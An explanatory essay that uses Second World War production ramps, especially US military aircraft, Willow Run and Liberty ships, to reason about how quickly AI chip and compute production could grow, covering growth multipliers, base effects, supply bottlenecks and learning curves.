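# Wartime production ramps as evidence on how fast AI compute could be built

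## How a production ramp is measured, and what AI compute consists of

A production ramp is the rise in a product's rate of output from its first units to its planned or peak rate. Governments have paid for very fast ramps in military aircraft, cargo ships and penicillin during the Second World War, Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 and 2021, and artillery shells since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. AI compute is the computing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. People who forecast AI progress cite these episodes as evidence of how quickly its physical production could grow, for example if a state gave it the priority that aircraft had in the United States in 1942.

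In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much AI compute a national project could buy. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, or about $122 billion at today's scale, and the Apollo program cost about 0.8%, or $244 billion. They estimated that a budget of that order could buy the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) by the end of 2027, drawing 7.4 gigawatts. Private companies already spend more than those budgets. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, projects that capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. Money is therefore less scarce than it was for most wartime products before the state stepped in, and the harder question is how fast the supply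 of factories, tools and power plants could grow in response.

### Wait, rate and ceiling

A production ramp has a wait, a rate and a ceiling. The wait is the time before new capacity opens, when output can rise only as much as existing plants allow. The rate is how fast output grows after that. The ceiling is the level of output at which some input runs out. The input that limits total output at a given moment is called the binding constraint.

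A forecast for humanoid robots shows how much this split matters. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many humanoids the world could make per year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Applying the growth rates of past demand shocks for the full three years gave 10 to 30 million. They then allowed for the time needed to build factories (6 to 9 months in China at best, two years or more in most Western countries) and for the supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. The world currently makes enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. With these limits, 5 to 10 million looked plausible, and only 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable. The historical growth rates were the same in both estimates, but in the second, most of the first year went to building capacity.

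The basic measure of the rate is the annual multiplier, one year's output divided by the previous year's. Over several years the average is

annual multiplier = (output in last year ÷ output in first year)^(1 ÷ number of years between them)

and, at a steady multiplier,

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(annual multiplier).

A multiplier of 2 means a doubling time of 12 months, 4 means 6 months, and 1.25 means a little over three years.

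Suppose a product's output rises from 100 units a year to 800 in three years, an average annual multiplier of 2. Suppose also that the first year is spent entirely on building a plant.

| Units per year | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total, years 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling from the start | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,400 |
| One year of building, then doubling | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
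| One year of building, then 800 by year 3 anyway | 100 | 100 | 283 | 800 | 1,183 |

A one-year delay at the same growth rate halves output in year 3 and, in this example, halves the total as well. To still reach 800 in year 3, output has to grow 2.83-fold a year once the plant opens. For the last row, a historian will report an annual multiplier of 2 if measuring from year 0, or 2.83 if measuring from the plant's opening. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who applies 2.83 from the day of the funding decision will predict about 2,260 units in year 3, nearly three times what the plant in the example delivered.

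Forecasters also use a third number, the multiplier after a demand shock divided by the multiplier before it. For US fighter planes in the Second World War, Denain and Rivière give multipliers of 1.25 before and 2.8 after, so growth accelerated by a factor of about 2.2. With the same acceleration, a product that was already growing 1.5-fold a year would grow about 3.3-fold a year.

### Small beginnings, and what to count

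Growth rates look large when the starting quantity is tiny, which is called the base effect. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production, about 16,000 units in 2025, has been doubling every 6 months, while production of robotic arms, about 570,000 units, doubles about every 8 years. Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 gives 75 million units a year, which they treat as highly speculative. The clearest wartime case is American synthetic rubber. By their figures, it went from no growth to a multiplier of 4.65 because the industry started from almost nothing.

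AI chips went through the same phase recently. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia sold about 6,100 H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and 32,500 in the fourth, more than five times as many. Between the second and third quarters of 2024, sales of the H100 and its close successor, the H200, rose by only 22%, but that was an increase of 142,000 chips, compared with 26,000 in late 2022. A comparison between a wartime ramp and AI compute therefore needs to account for how big each industry already was.

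The unit of measurement matters just as much. If an aircraft plant switches from light trainers to four-engined bombers, the number of aircraft it builds may fall while their total weight rises, and their total value may rise faster still. All three figures can be correct, because a bomber takes more work to build than a trainer. AI chips differ in performance as aircraft differ in size, and their performance changes quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65% in number between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

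Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different chips to H100-equivalents so they can be added together. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, so one Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3. This ratio is based on chip specifications, but performance on real workloads also depends on memory and on the links between chips. The underlying sales figures are also estimates, mostly calculated from company revenue and prices, with 90% intervals that typically extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure.

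Wartime statistics mostly describe yearly production, whereas AI forecasters often care about the accumulated stock, because that is what a company can train a model on. The stock at the end of a year is last year's stock plus the year's production, minus retirements. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, while production was 2.7 times that of 2024. The two rates were close because growth had been fast for a while, but they can differ. The tripling implies that about 13 million of the 20 million were added in 2025. If production stayed at 13 million the next year, the stock would still grow by about two-thirds.

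Some of the chips sold are not yet in use. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. With growth this fast, a three-month delay means that a fifth of the world's AI compute has been sold but is not yet running.

### From wafer to running server

AI compute begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon 12 inches across. A factory called a fab builds up circuits on the wafer layer by layer. It prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all leading AI processors. It cuts each finished wafer into rectangles called dies. For a large AI processor, a wafer provides only some dozens of usable dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

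A processor die needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in their own fabs. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the processor die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. A failure at this stage can scrap a good processor along with good memory. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that a chip is sold about 10 weeks after its wafer is finished and about 8 weeks after packaging starts.

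Manufacturers then mount the chips in servers, with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Data center operators install the servers and connect them to power. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

The computing power that the industry adds in a year is then, roughly,

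added compute = wafers × good chips per wafer × performance per chip.

The number of good chips per wafer is dies per wafer times yield, divided by the number of dies in each chip, minus chips lost in packaging. Multiplying this by the number of wafers gives only the number of chips the wafers would allow. Packaging capacity and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also limit how many chips can be made, and the capacity of powered sites limits how many can run.

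In a hypothetical example with round numbers, 10,000 wafers yield 60 dies each, 80% of the dies work, and each chip uses two. That is enough for 240,000 chips. If each performs like 2.5 H100s, they total 600,000 H100-equivalents. If there is only enough HBM for 150,000 chips, output drops to 375,000 H100-equivalents, and a second fab would not increase it. At 1,200 watts per chip, doubled for the rest of the data center, those 150,000 chips need 360 megawatts. If the sites can supply only 180 megawatts, half of the chips would sit unused.

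Something like this has already happened in the AI chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. They could have obtained more wafers by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but not more HBM. A government that spent heavily on processor fabs that year would not have relieved the HBM shortage.

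### How fast AI compute is growing now

In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. In 2023 it grew about 6-fold, after ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s. That growth reflected both a real surge in demand and a small starting base, and it substantially raises any average that includes it. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate, which measured growth from 2022, was 3.3-fold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, though the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

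The figure of 2.5 combines an increase in the number of chips with improvements in the chips themselves, so it is the wrong number to compare with aircraft or ship production. Adding up Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips makes it possible to roughly separate the two effects, comparing the first nine months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. The spending figure comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis and covers a slightly different list of chips.

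| January–September 2025 relative to January–September 2024 | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips sold | 1.3 |
| Spending on AI chips, adjusted for inflation | 1.7 |
| Computing capacity sold, in H100-equivalents | 2.8 |

The average chip was thus about 2.2 times as powerful as a year before. The chip count is uncertain because the 2024 figure includes 750,000 older Amazon chips that Epoch AI marks as speculative and that drop out of the data in 2025. Without them, the number of chips grew 1.5-fold and performance per chip 2-fold. With or without them, better chips contributed more to the growth in compute than additional chips did.

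That was an unusual year, in which buyers moved to Nvidia's much stronger Blackwell generation. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Dividing the current 2.5-fold growth by that leaves about 1.6-fold annual growth in the number of chips. This estimate is rough because the performance figure describes chips as they are released, while the 2.5 depends on which chips people buy. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of AI development, made a similar forecast earlier. It expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.65 from chip production and 1.35 from more efficient chips.

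Counting chips understates how fast the factories expanded, because today's chips are physically bigger products. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200, and TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold during 2025 while the number of chips grew much less. Counting aircraft would similarly understate the growth of aircraft factories if the average aircraft had doubled in weight.

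The multiplier comparable to the 2.8 for wartime fighter planes is therefore between 1.3 and 1.65 if output is counted in chips, and perhaps 1.9 if it is measured by something closer to weight. The rest of the growth in AI compute comes from new designs and finer manufacturing processes. These take years of engineering, and building more plants would not obviously speed them up.

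## US military aircraft, 1940 to 1944

American aircraft production is one of the best documented wartime ramps, and forecasters cite it often. Yearly output of military aircraft rose from about 2,200 in 1939 to more than 96,000 in 1944. The aircraft also became much heavier, so historians of the industry often measure output in airframe weight, the weight of an aircraft's structure without its engines. The figures below come from the Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1953*, which compiled official records of aircraft the armed services accepted from the factories.

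| Year | Military aircraft | Annual multiplier | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,195 | – | 10.1 | – |
| 1940 | 6,019 | 2.7 | 23.1 | 2.3 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 81.4 | 3.5 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 275.9 | 3.4 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 654.7 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 962.4 | 1.5 |
| 1945 | 47,714 | 0.5 | 540.5 | 0.6 |

A common figure for the rise in the weight of aircraft produced from 1939 to 1944 is 64-fold, or a doubling every ten months. The official series for military aircraft rises 95-fold, or a doubling about every nine months. The number of aircraft produced rose 44-fold, doubling about every eleven months.

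The growth rate behind these averages fell steadily. From December 1940 to December 1941, the monthly weight of new aircraft rose from 3.2 to 12.3 million pounds, doubling about every 6 months. The doubling time was about 8 months during 1942 and 11 months during 1943. The absolute increase in yearly output still grew, from 58 million pounds in 1941 to 379 million in 1943.

The multiplier for 1944 is low because the services cut their orders after monthly production peaked in March at 9,113 aircraft. They had more aircraft than they needed, so the 1944 figure is weak evidence of how much the factories could have built.

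Aircraft production in 1942 was worth about $5.8 billion, or roughly 3.5% of US GDP, a little above the share that AI capital spending is reaching in 2026. Output by weight then grew 2.4-fold in 1943 and 1.5-fold in 1944. These two years are a closer comparison for AI compute than 1941, when output grew 3.5-fold but the industry started at about half a percent of GDP.

### Trainers, fighters and bombers

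The total weight of aircraft built grew faster than their number because the mix changed. Almost half of the military aircraft built in 1941 were trainers, compared with 8% in 1944. The average aircraft weighed about 3,800 pounds in 1940 and 10,000 in 1944. In Germany, the average weight fell as the country turned to small defensive fighters. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, German aircraft output rose by just under 60% in number from 1943 to 1944 but by only 23% in weight.

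Production of a single aircraft type can grow much faster than the industry's total output. The Army and Navy accepted 61 heavy bombers in 1940, 313 in 1941 and 2,576 in 1942. The eightfold increase in 1942 was due partly to the low starting point and partly to heavy bombers having first claim on resources. The government could increase production of one type partly by making less of others, as it did in 1944, when trainer production fell by more than 60% while fighter production rose by 62%.

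Denain and Rivière used fighters as their case, with a multiplier of 2.8. In the official series, the number of fighters grew 2.6-fold in 1941, 2.4-fold in 1942, 2.2-fold in 1943 and 1.6-fold in 1944. By weight, growth averaged 2.8-fold a year from 1940 to 1943. A forecast that applies the fighter record for more than three years should therefore use a lower or declining multiplier.

### Three different starting points

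Published figures for US aircraft production in 1939 differ by a factor of six. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 921 warplanes but doesn't explain what that number includes. It may leave out some customers or types. The Aircraft Industries Association's 1953 handbook gives 2,195 military aircraft, and an earlier edition, which relied on a general's testimony to Congress, gives 2,141. Rumerman's *The American Aerospace Industry During World War II* gives fewer than 6,000 planes, which is consistent with the Association's total of 5,856 aircraft of all kinds, most of them civilian.

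The doubling time depends heavily on the starting figure. Reaching the 1944 output of 96,318 aircraft implies a doubling time of 9 months from a start of 921, 11 months from 2,195 and 15 months from 5,856. Starting from 5,856 is arguably fairest for the industry as a whole, since civilian factories and workers moved to military production. But a small private plane took far less industrial capacity to build than a bomber, which is another reason to measure output by weight rather than by number of aircraft. Including civilian aircraft, total airframe weight rose 77-fold.

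### The targets

President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, as German armies were overrunning western Europe. *Industry and World War II* (Harr, 1965), written by the head of the industry's trade association, quotes the wartime general manager of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, who did not know at first whether Roosevelt meant a yearly rate or a total force. Monthly production reached a rate of 50,000 a year in August 1942, 27 months after the call. Output over twelve months first exceeded 50,000 aircraft in the year ending February 1943.

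After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Roosevelt raised the targets to 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943. Output was 80% of the first target and 69% of the second. Even in the best twelve months of the war, from September 1943 to August 1944, factories built only about 101,000 aircraft. Production planners were more cautious. Harr reports that three weeks after Pearl Harbor they aimed for just over 66,000 a year by 1944, a level the industry passed in 1943.

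The fastest buildup of the war fell well short of what Roosevelt ordered but beat what the planners expected. Roosevelt set his targets partly to get industry to think bigger, so the shortfall is weak evidence that anything went wrong and better evidence that announced targets shouldn't be treated as forecasts.

### What came before the surge

The expansion began with British and French orders. In June 1938 the British Air Ministry ordered 200 Hudson bombers from Lockheed, which Harr calls the largest order any American aircraft maker received between the wars. France ordered $2 million worth of engines from Pratt & Whitney that year and $85 million worth the next. By 1940 the two governments had ordered more than 6,000 aircraft for about $573 million, roughly seven times the value of the US aircraft industry's 1936 output.

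Britain and France also paid for American factories. French advances allowed Pratt & Whitney to double its floor space in Connecticut and Wright, the other large engine maker, to triple its own. Together the two countries put about $72 million into American plants, and by one estimate this brought the whole expansion forward by a year. Floor space figures in the Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1945* are consistent with that account. During 1939, engine factories grew by 75%, from 1.7 to 3.0 million square feet, and the whole industry's floor space grew by 39%.

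The US government was slower to act. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, records that Roosevelt asked Congress for $300 million and at least 3,000 more planes in January 1939. It says the United States then took no further decisive steps to rearm in the more than eight months between the German attacks on Poland and France. In March 1940 the Army even agreed to let British and French deliveries go ahead of its own.

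Output was slow to rise. Factories delivered 1.9 million pounds of military aircraft in May 1940, the month of Roosevelt's call, and 1.6 million in September. Growth became rapid only at the end of the year, largely in factories that had been expanding since 1938 or 1939. The industry reached its peak 46 months after May 1940 and almost six years after the first British order. AI chip makers have had a comparable period of large private orders since late 2022, which would favor a fast start if a government now stepped in, but the easiest expansion may already have happened as a result of those orders.

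### From a design to the 500th aircraft

Most of the aircraft the United States built in the war came from designs already under way by mid-1940. *The Production Record* gives the design dates and total output of the Army's twelve main combat types, 122,162 aircraft. Engineers had started work on nine of the twelve types before June 1940, and those nine account for 82% of the aircraft. The only later design that factories built in very large numbers was the P-47 fighter, begun in July 1940. Harr adds that only four of the 19 major models US forces used in the war were in production in mid-1940.

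A typical aircraft type took two to three years from the start of design to the first few production aircraft, and about another year to reach the 500th. According to the official history, quantity production was well under way at that point.

| Type | Design began | First production aircraft | 500th aircraft | Months from first to 500th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-40 fighter | March 1937 | May 1940 | November 1940 | 6 |
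| B-24 heavy bomber | September 1938 | June 1941 | June 1942 | 12 |
| P-51 fighter | May 1940 | August 1941 | May 1942 | 9 |
| B-29 very heavy bomber | June 1940 | July 1943 | July 1944 | 12 |
| P-47 fighter | July 1940 | December 1941 | December 1942 | 12 |
| A-26 light bomber | January 1941 | September 1943 | November 1944 | 14 |

The emergency shortened the process. Excluding the B-17 bomber, which waited years for a large order, types designed before 1939 took about four and a quarter years to reach 500 aircraft, and later types took about three. For the ten types with complete dates, the whole gain came from the stage before the first production aircraft, which shrank from about 39 months to 24. Going from the first production aircraft to the 500th took 13 months on average for both older and newer designs. For every type, this second stage took place between 1940 and 1944, with ample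 funding and the highest urgency, so money alone does not seem to have shortened it to much less than a year.

The 500th aircraft was not always ready for combat. Republic had an experimental P-47 flying within ten months and started production before testing was complete. Further tests exposed faults, and the Army restricted the first batch to noncombat use. The P-47 entered combat in 1943.

### Willow Run

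Willow Run, the program's most famous factory, was also one of the slowest to start. Ford began building the plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941 to make B-24 bombers on a moving assembly line, as it made cars. Consolidated (later Consolidated Vultee) had designed the B-24 and was building it in San Diego. Ford's engineers found that drawings existed for only about 80% of the aircraft and that many contradicted each other. Foremen at the aircraft makers knew much of the missing information, but it had not been written down. Ford redrew everything, turning about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow.

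The plant produced almost nothing for nearly two years, and the government considered taking it over. *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Army Air Forces statistics, lists how many B-24s the Army accepted from each factory.

| B-24s accepted | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, Willow Run | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 | 1,486 |
| Consolidated, San Diego | 169 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 | 631 |

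In 1944 Willow Run averaged 333 bombers a month, or one every 2.2 hours around the clock. It produced 92.6 million pounds of airframes that year, the highest annual total of any American plant and more than half of Germany's total. Its output in its second year was 54 times that of its first, an extreme example of the base effect, in which growth looks large because the starting output was small.

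Ford's inexperience probably explains only part of the delay. Consolidated had designed the B-24, but its own new plant at Fort Worth delivered just 50 B-24s and transport versions in 1942 and 1,233 in 1943. That was about the same as Willow Run, though Ford's plant was built for a much higher rate. San Diego reached volume production a year earlier because it was expanding a line that had made B-24s since before Pearl Harbor, while Willow Run and Fort Worth were both starting new ones.

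National acceptances of the B-24 peaked at 964 in May 1944, so the Army was still taking nearly all it could get in the first half of that year, Willow Run's best. Some accounts hold that the plant succeeded too late, when the Army wanted the larger, longer-range B-29 instead, but this is true only after the May peak. B-24 acceptances halved to 469 by December and were zero by July 1945, while B-29 acceptances rose from 54 in January 1944 to 375 in July 1945. Willow Run, designed around one product, was fully useful for about a year and a half after roughly two years of preparation. A fab or data center built around one generation of AI chips could face the same problem sooner, because chip generations change faster.

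### The binding constraint moves

In 1940 and 1941 the aircraft industry was mainly short of factories and machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. Between July 1940 and the end of 1944, $3.8 billion in aircraft factories and equipment went into place, mostly with federal money through the Defense Plant Corporation, but less than a fifth of it was there by the end of 1941. New buildings could also lack tools. Martin's plant in Omaha was supposed to be fully equipped by January 1942 but had half of its machine tools by then. Spending on construction peaked at the end of 1942, and spending on equipment peaked two quarters later.

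By the end of 1942 most aircraft factories had their tools, and the main shortage became materials, especially aluminum. The government had expanded aluminum production to meet its aircraft targets, but it then kept raising those targets. Even when there was enough raw metal, factories could lack the right sheets, forgings or extrusions. Manufacturers made this worse by hoarding. The shortage eased after the second quarter of 1943, when the government began to allocate steel, copper and aluminum centrally under its Controlled Materials Plan.

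Labor was the third worry. Employment in the industry, including subcontractors, grew from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. So many workers left in 1942 that manufacturers had to hire 2,100 for every 1,000 they added. They broke the work into simple steps that newcomers, many of them women, could learn. *The Production Record* finds it debatable whether the industry ever had an overall labor shortage. The lack of skilled workers and supervisors was more serious.

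A shortage of managers also limited the expansion throughout. The five largest airframe makers had about 3,500 employees each in late 1938 and more than 100,000 each five years later. According to a postwar study quoted in the official history, the time companies needed to expand their management was "one of the principal factors limiting the speed" of the expansion.

Officials disagreed about what was limiting aircraft production. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, who chaired the government's Aircraft Production Board, blamed a lag in production mainly on poor management, while the Army Air Forces insisted that the cause was a shortage of materials. Relieving one shortage usually raised output only until another limited it, and the government had to work on all of them at once. If officials with access to every factory could not agree on the cause of the lag, a forecaster looking at AI compute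 from outside should be cautious about naming one binding constraint several years ahead.

More factories and workers accounted for only part of the growth. By the official history's estimates, floor space rose perhaps 12-fold and the workforce perhaps 16-fold from 1940 to 1944, while the weight of airframes produced, including spare parts, rose 45-fold. Output per worker nearly tripled as manufacturers replaced small-batch methods with assembly lines and their workers learned the job.

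### What design changes cost

Assembly lines work best when the product stays the same, but combat kept exposing faults and creating new needs. Even small changes affected the whole aircraft. When the Navy wanted more guns on its Wildcat fighter, the manufacturer needed more than 4,000 engineering orders. Flight tests of the B-29 led to 900 design changes before large-scale production began.

To solve this, the Army kept the production lines running on a standard model and altered the finished aircraft elsewhere. Its first modification center opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. Twelve were operating by July, and 28 opened during the war. At their peak they had 5 million square feet of floor space and more than 45,000 workers, who added guns, armor, radios and fuel tanks or fitted aircraft for the desert or the Arctic.

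Modifying finished aircraft was very inefficient. In one case workers spent 8,000 hours altering an aircraft that had taken 9,000 to build. Some accounts put modification at a quarter to a half of all labor on military aircraft. That is hard to reconcile with 45,000 modification workers in an industry of 2.1 million, even after adding some 28,000 men at two Army depots in Europe that worked mostly on modifications. The high figures probably describe particular types, such as heavy bombers, or particular periods. The Army waited until the summer of 1944, when production was comfortably ahead of need, to accept the risk of delays and move more of these changes onto the assembly lines.

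The output series counts aircraft when the services accepted them, before most modifications, so a bomber could enter the statistics weeks before it was fit for combat. The count also overstates the usable force because spare parts were short. Early in the war both the government and the manufacturers wanted high totals of complete aircraft, and they neglected spares. By the summer of 1941 the Army was using about a fifth of its new deliveries for parts. As late as August 1943 it ordered a cut of up to 200 new B-24s so that factories could make spares for those already flying.

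## Liberty ships and the learning curve

American merchant ship production grew even faster than aircraft production from 1941 to 1943. The United States Maritime Commission, a federal agency, ordered most of the ships. The table gives its deliveries in deadweight tons, a measure of how much weight a ship can carry.

| Year | Deliveries (million deadweight tons, approximate) | Annual multiplier |
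|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 1.1 | – |
| 1942 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| 1943 | 19.2 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 16.3 | 0.8 |

The 1943 total was 1,896 ships. According to the history *United States Maritime Commission*, that was over 500 more than the American merchant fleet had at the time of Pearl Harbor. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* puts the Commission's wartime total at 5,695 ships, including 2,708 Liberty ships. These were plain freighters about 440 feet long that yards built to a single design.

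As with aircraft, the surge followed long preparation. The United States Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1945* (1946) credits a 1936 law with reviving the industry in the years before Pearl Harbor. In September 1940, a British mission arrived with authority to order 60 freighters and with plans that became the basis for the Liberty design.

New yards still started quickly. California Shipbuilding (Calship) in Los Angeles received its first Liberty contract in March 1941. Shipbuilding History's *California Shipbuilding* shows that Calship laid its first keel that May and delivered the ship in February 1942, 11 months after the contract. By September 1942 it had delivered 56 ships, according to the list *Contracts for Liberty ships awarded by Maritime Commission*. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run had produced almost nothing at the same age. A freighter is much simpler than a bomber,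 and a yard can start on a hull before the yard itself is finished.

### Moving work off the ways

A yard builds a hull on a way, a sloping berth that leads down to the water. Time on the way was usually the bottleneck, according to Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog. Traditional yards did most of the work there, raising the frame and riveting on plates one at a time. The Liberty yards did as much as possible somewhere else:

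1. Workers cut steel plates with gas torches, using the same patterns for every ship.
2. On flat ground near the ways, welders joined the plates into large sections, such as part of the bottom or a complete deckhouse. They could turn a section over and weld facing downward, which is faster and easier to learn than welding overhead.
3. Cranes carried the sections to the way, where another crew lined them up and welded them together.
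4. The yard launched the hull, started the next one in its place and finished the floating ship at a dock.

Welding suited this system because it eliminated the thousands of punched holes that had to line up and the team of workers needed for each rivet. According to a University of Houston account, Henry Kaiser, whose companies ran several of the yards, also divided the work so that each newcomer had to learn only one small part of it.

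The number of ships a yard can launch depends on its ways and on how long each hull occupies one:

launches per year = number of ways × 365 ÷ days on the way.

Oregon Shipbuilding in Portland opened with 8 ways, and Shipbuilding History's *Oregon Shipbuilding* shows that the yard's first ship spent 153 days on one of them. At that speed the yard could have launched 19 ships a year. It later had 11 ways, and in mid-1943 it sustained a pace of 17 days per ship on each way, enough for about 236 ships a year. The extra ways multiplied launching capacity by only 1.4, while shorter times on the way multiplied it by 9, for a total increase of about 12-fold. Calship added more ways, going from 8 to 14. Across the yards, average time on the way fell by 80% between the first round of ships and the tenth.

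The record time is much less informative. A yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel, but this was a publicity exercise, and no yard sustained that pace.

Time on the way also fell ninefold, much more than the labor in each ship. The first Liberty ships took roughly 1.1 million hours of labor each, and by the end of 1943 the average was about half a million. Most of the extra speed must therefore have come from more people working on each ship at once and from work done before the keel was laid. Oregon employed over 35,000 people at its peak and Calship 40,000. The yards' assembly areas and cranes were also new plant, though they don't appear in a count of ways.

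### The learning curve

The fall in hours per ship is a standard example of a learning curve, in which the labor or cost of a unit falls as cumulative output grows. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who later helped run American aircraft production, proposed the usual formula in 1936:

hours for unit *n* = hours for the first unit × *n*^(−*b*).

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the hours by 2^(−*b*). Wright estimated that the hours for aircraft fell by about 20% per doubling, which makes *b* about 0.32.

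Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labor to assemble a B-17 bomber in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944, so the hours fell about sevenfold. Suppose, in round numbers, that its cumulative output grew 50-fold over the same period, from 100 aircraft to 5,000. Then

*b* = ln 7 ÷ ln 50 ≈ 0.50,

and each doubling reduced labor by 29%. Wright's 20% would have brought the figure down only to about 40,000 hours. Either Boeing learned unusually fast or something besides experience helped. One candidate is subcontracting. Outside firms made about a tenth of the industry's output by weight in 1940 and roughly half over the war as a whole, so some of Boeing's hours may have moved to other factories.

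The formula also shows how much output could grow through learning alone. With a fixed workforce, monthly output is proportional to *n*^*b*, so cumulative output grows with time to the power 1 ÷ (1 − *b*). If hours per ship fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, output in the second year is 1.8 times that of the first. It then grows 1.3-fold in the third year and 1.2-fold in the fourth, because each doubling takes longer than the last. Merchant ship output grew 7.4-fold in 1942, far more than learning with a fixed workforce could have produced.

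### Cranes and cracked hulls

Earlier economists, notably Leonard Rapping in a 1965 study, attributed the fall in hours per Liberty ship mostly to learning by workers and by the yards as organizations. But the yards also kept adding cranes and other equipment as they built more ships, so a statistical analysis that leaves out equipment will overstate the effect of learning.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to measure that investment, and including it markedly changed the estimated rate of learning. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, summarize the result as showing that earlier work largely overestimated learning and that labor productivity improved mostly because of the higher capital stock. An earlier draft about Calship (Thompson 1997) had gone further, attributing virtually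 all of the gain to added capital, lower quality, new production technology and fuller use of the yard. The published version makes a weaker claim, which seems wise because in most of manufacturing, doubling output per worker would take roughly a tenfold increase in capital per worker. Equipment could have mattered more in shipyards, since they opened half built, and some of the first ships from Richmond were ready before the yard was.

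Quality fell as the yards sped up. A crack in a riveted hull tends to stop at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull is in effect one continuous piece of steel, so a crack can keep going. The steel of the time also became brittle in cold water, and a few ships broke in two. Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew, and found that part of the measured productivity gain came from letting quality fall. The decline had limits, since builders expected the ships to last about five years and many were still in service in the 1960s.

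The yards seem to have kept what they did learn. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, estimated that the yards lost much less of their know-how over time than earlier studies had reported, and possibly none.

Lafond and colleagues looked for the same effects across the whole war economy, using 152 monthly series on labor per unit and cost data for more than 500 military products. Normally, output and experience both grow steadily over time, so the effect of experience is very hard to separate from that of time. War production rose steeply and then fell, so experience did not grow steadily and the two effects are easier to separate. Production of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours per vehicle kept falling, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current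 rate of production. Kazuhiro Mishina's detailed study of Boeing's Seattle plant found instead that productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled down, but Lafond and colleagues did not find that pattern in their wider data.

On average, they attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience with the product and half to a time trend independent of that experience, though the split varied a great deal by product. A surge in orders can speed up the savings from experience but not those from the time trend, which may include ideas from other industries.

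### What orders did to aircraft plants

Classic learning curves are also hard to interpret because governments prefer to order from plants that already perform well. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) tested for this with the monthly reports that American aircraft makers had to file, covering 61 plants and 83 models. The reports gave each plant's floor space, its shifts, and the hours of labor in the last aircraft of the month, including work on subassemblies done elsewhere. Production lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive a year earlier, and their lead did not grow afterward. This suggests that better plants got more orders, which weakens the curve as evidence of learning.

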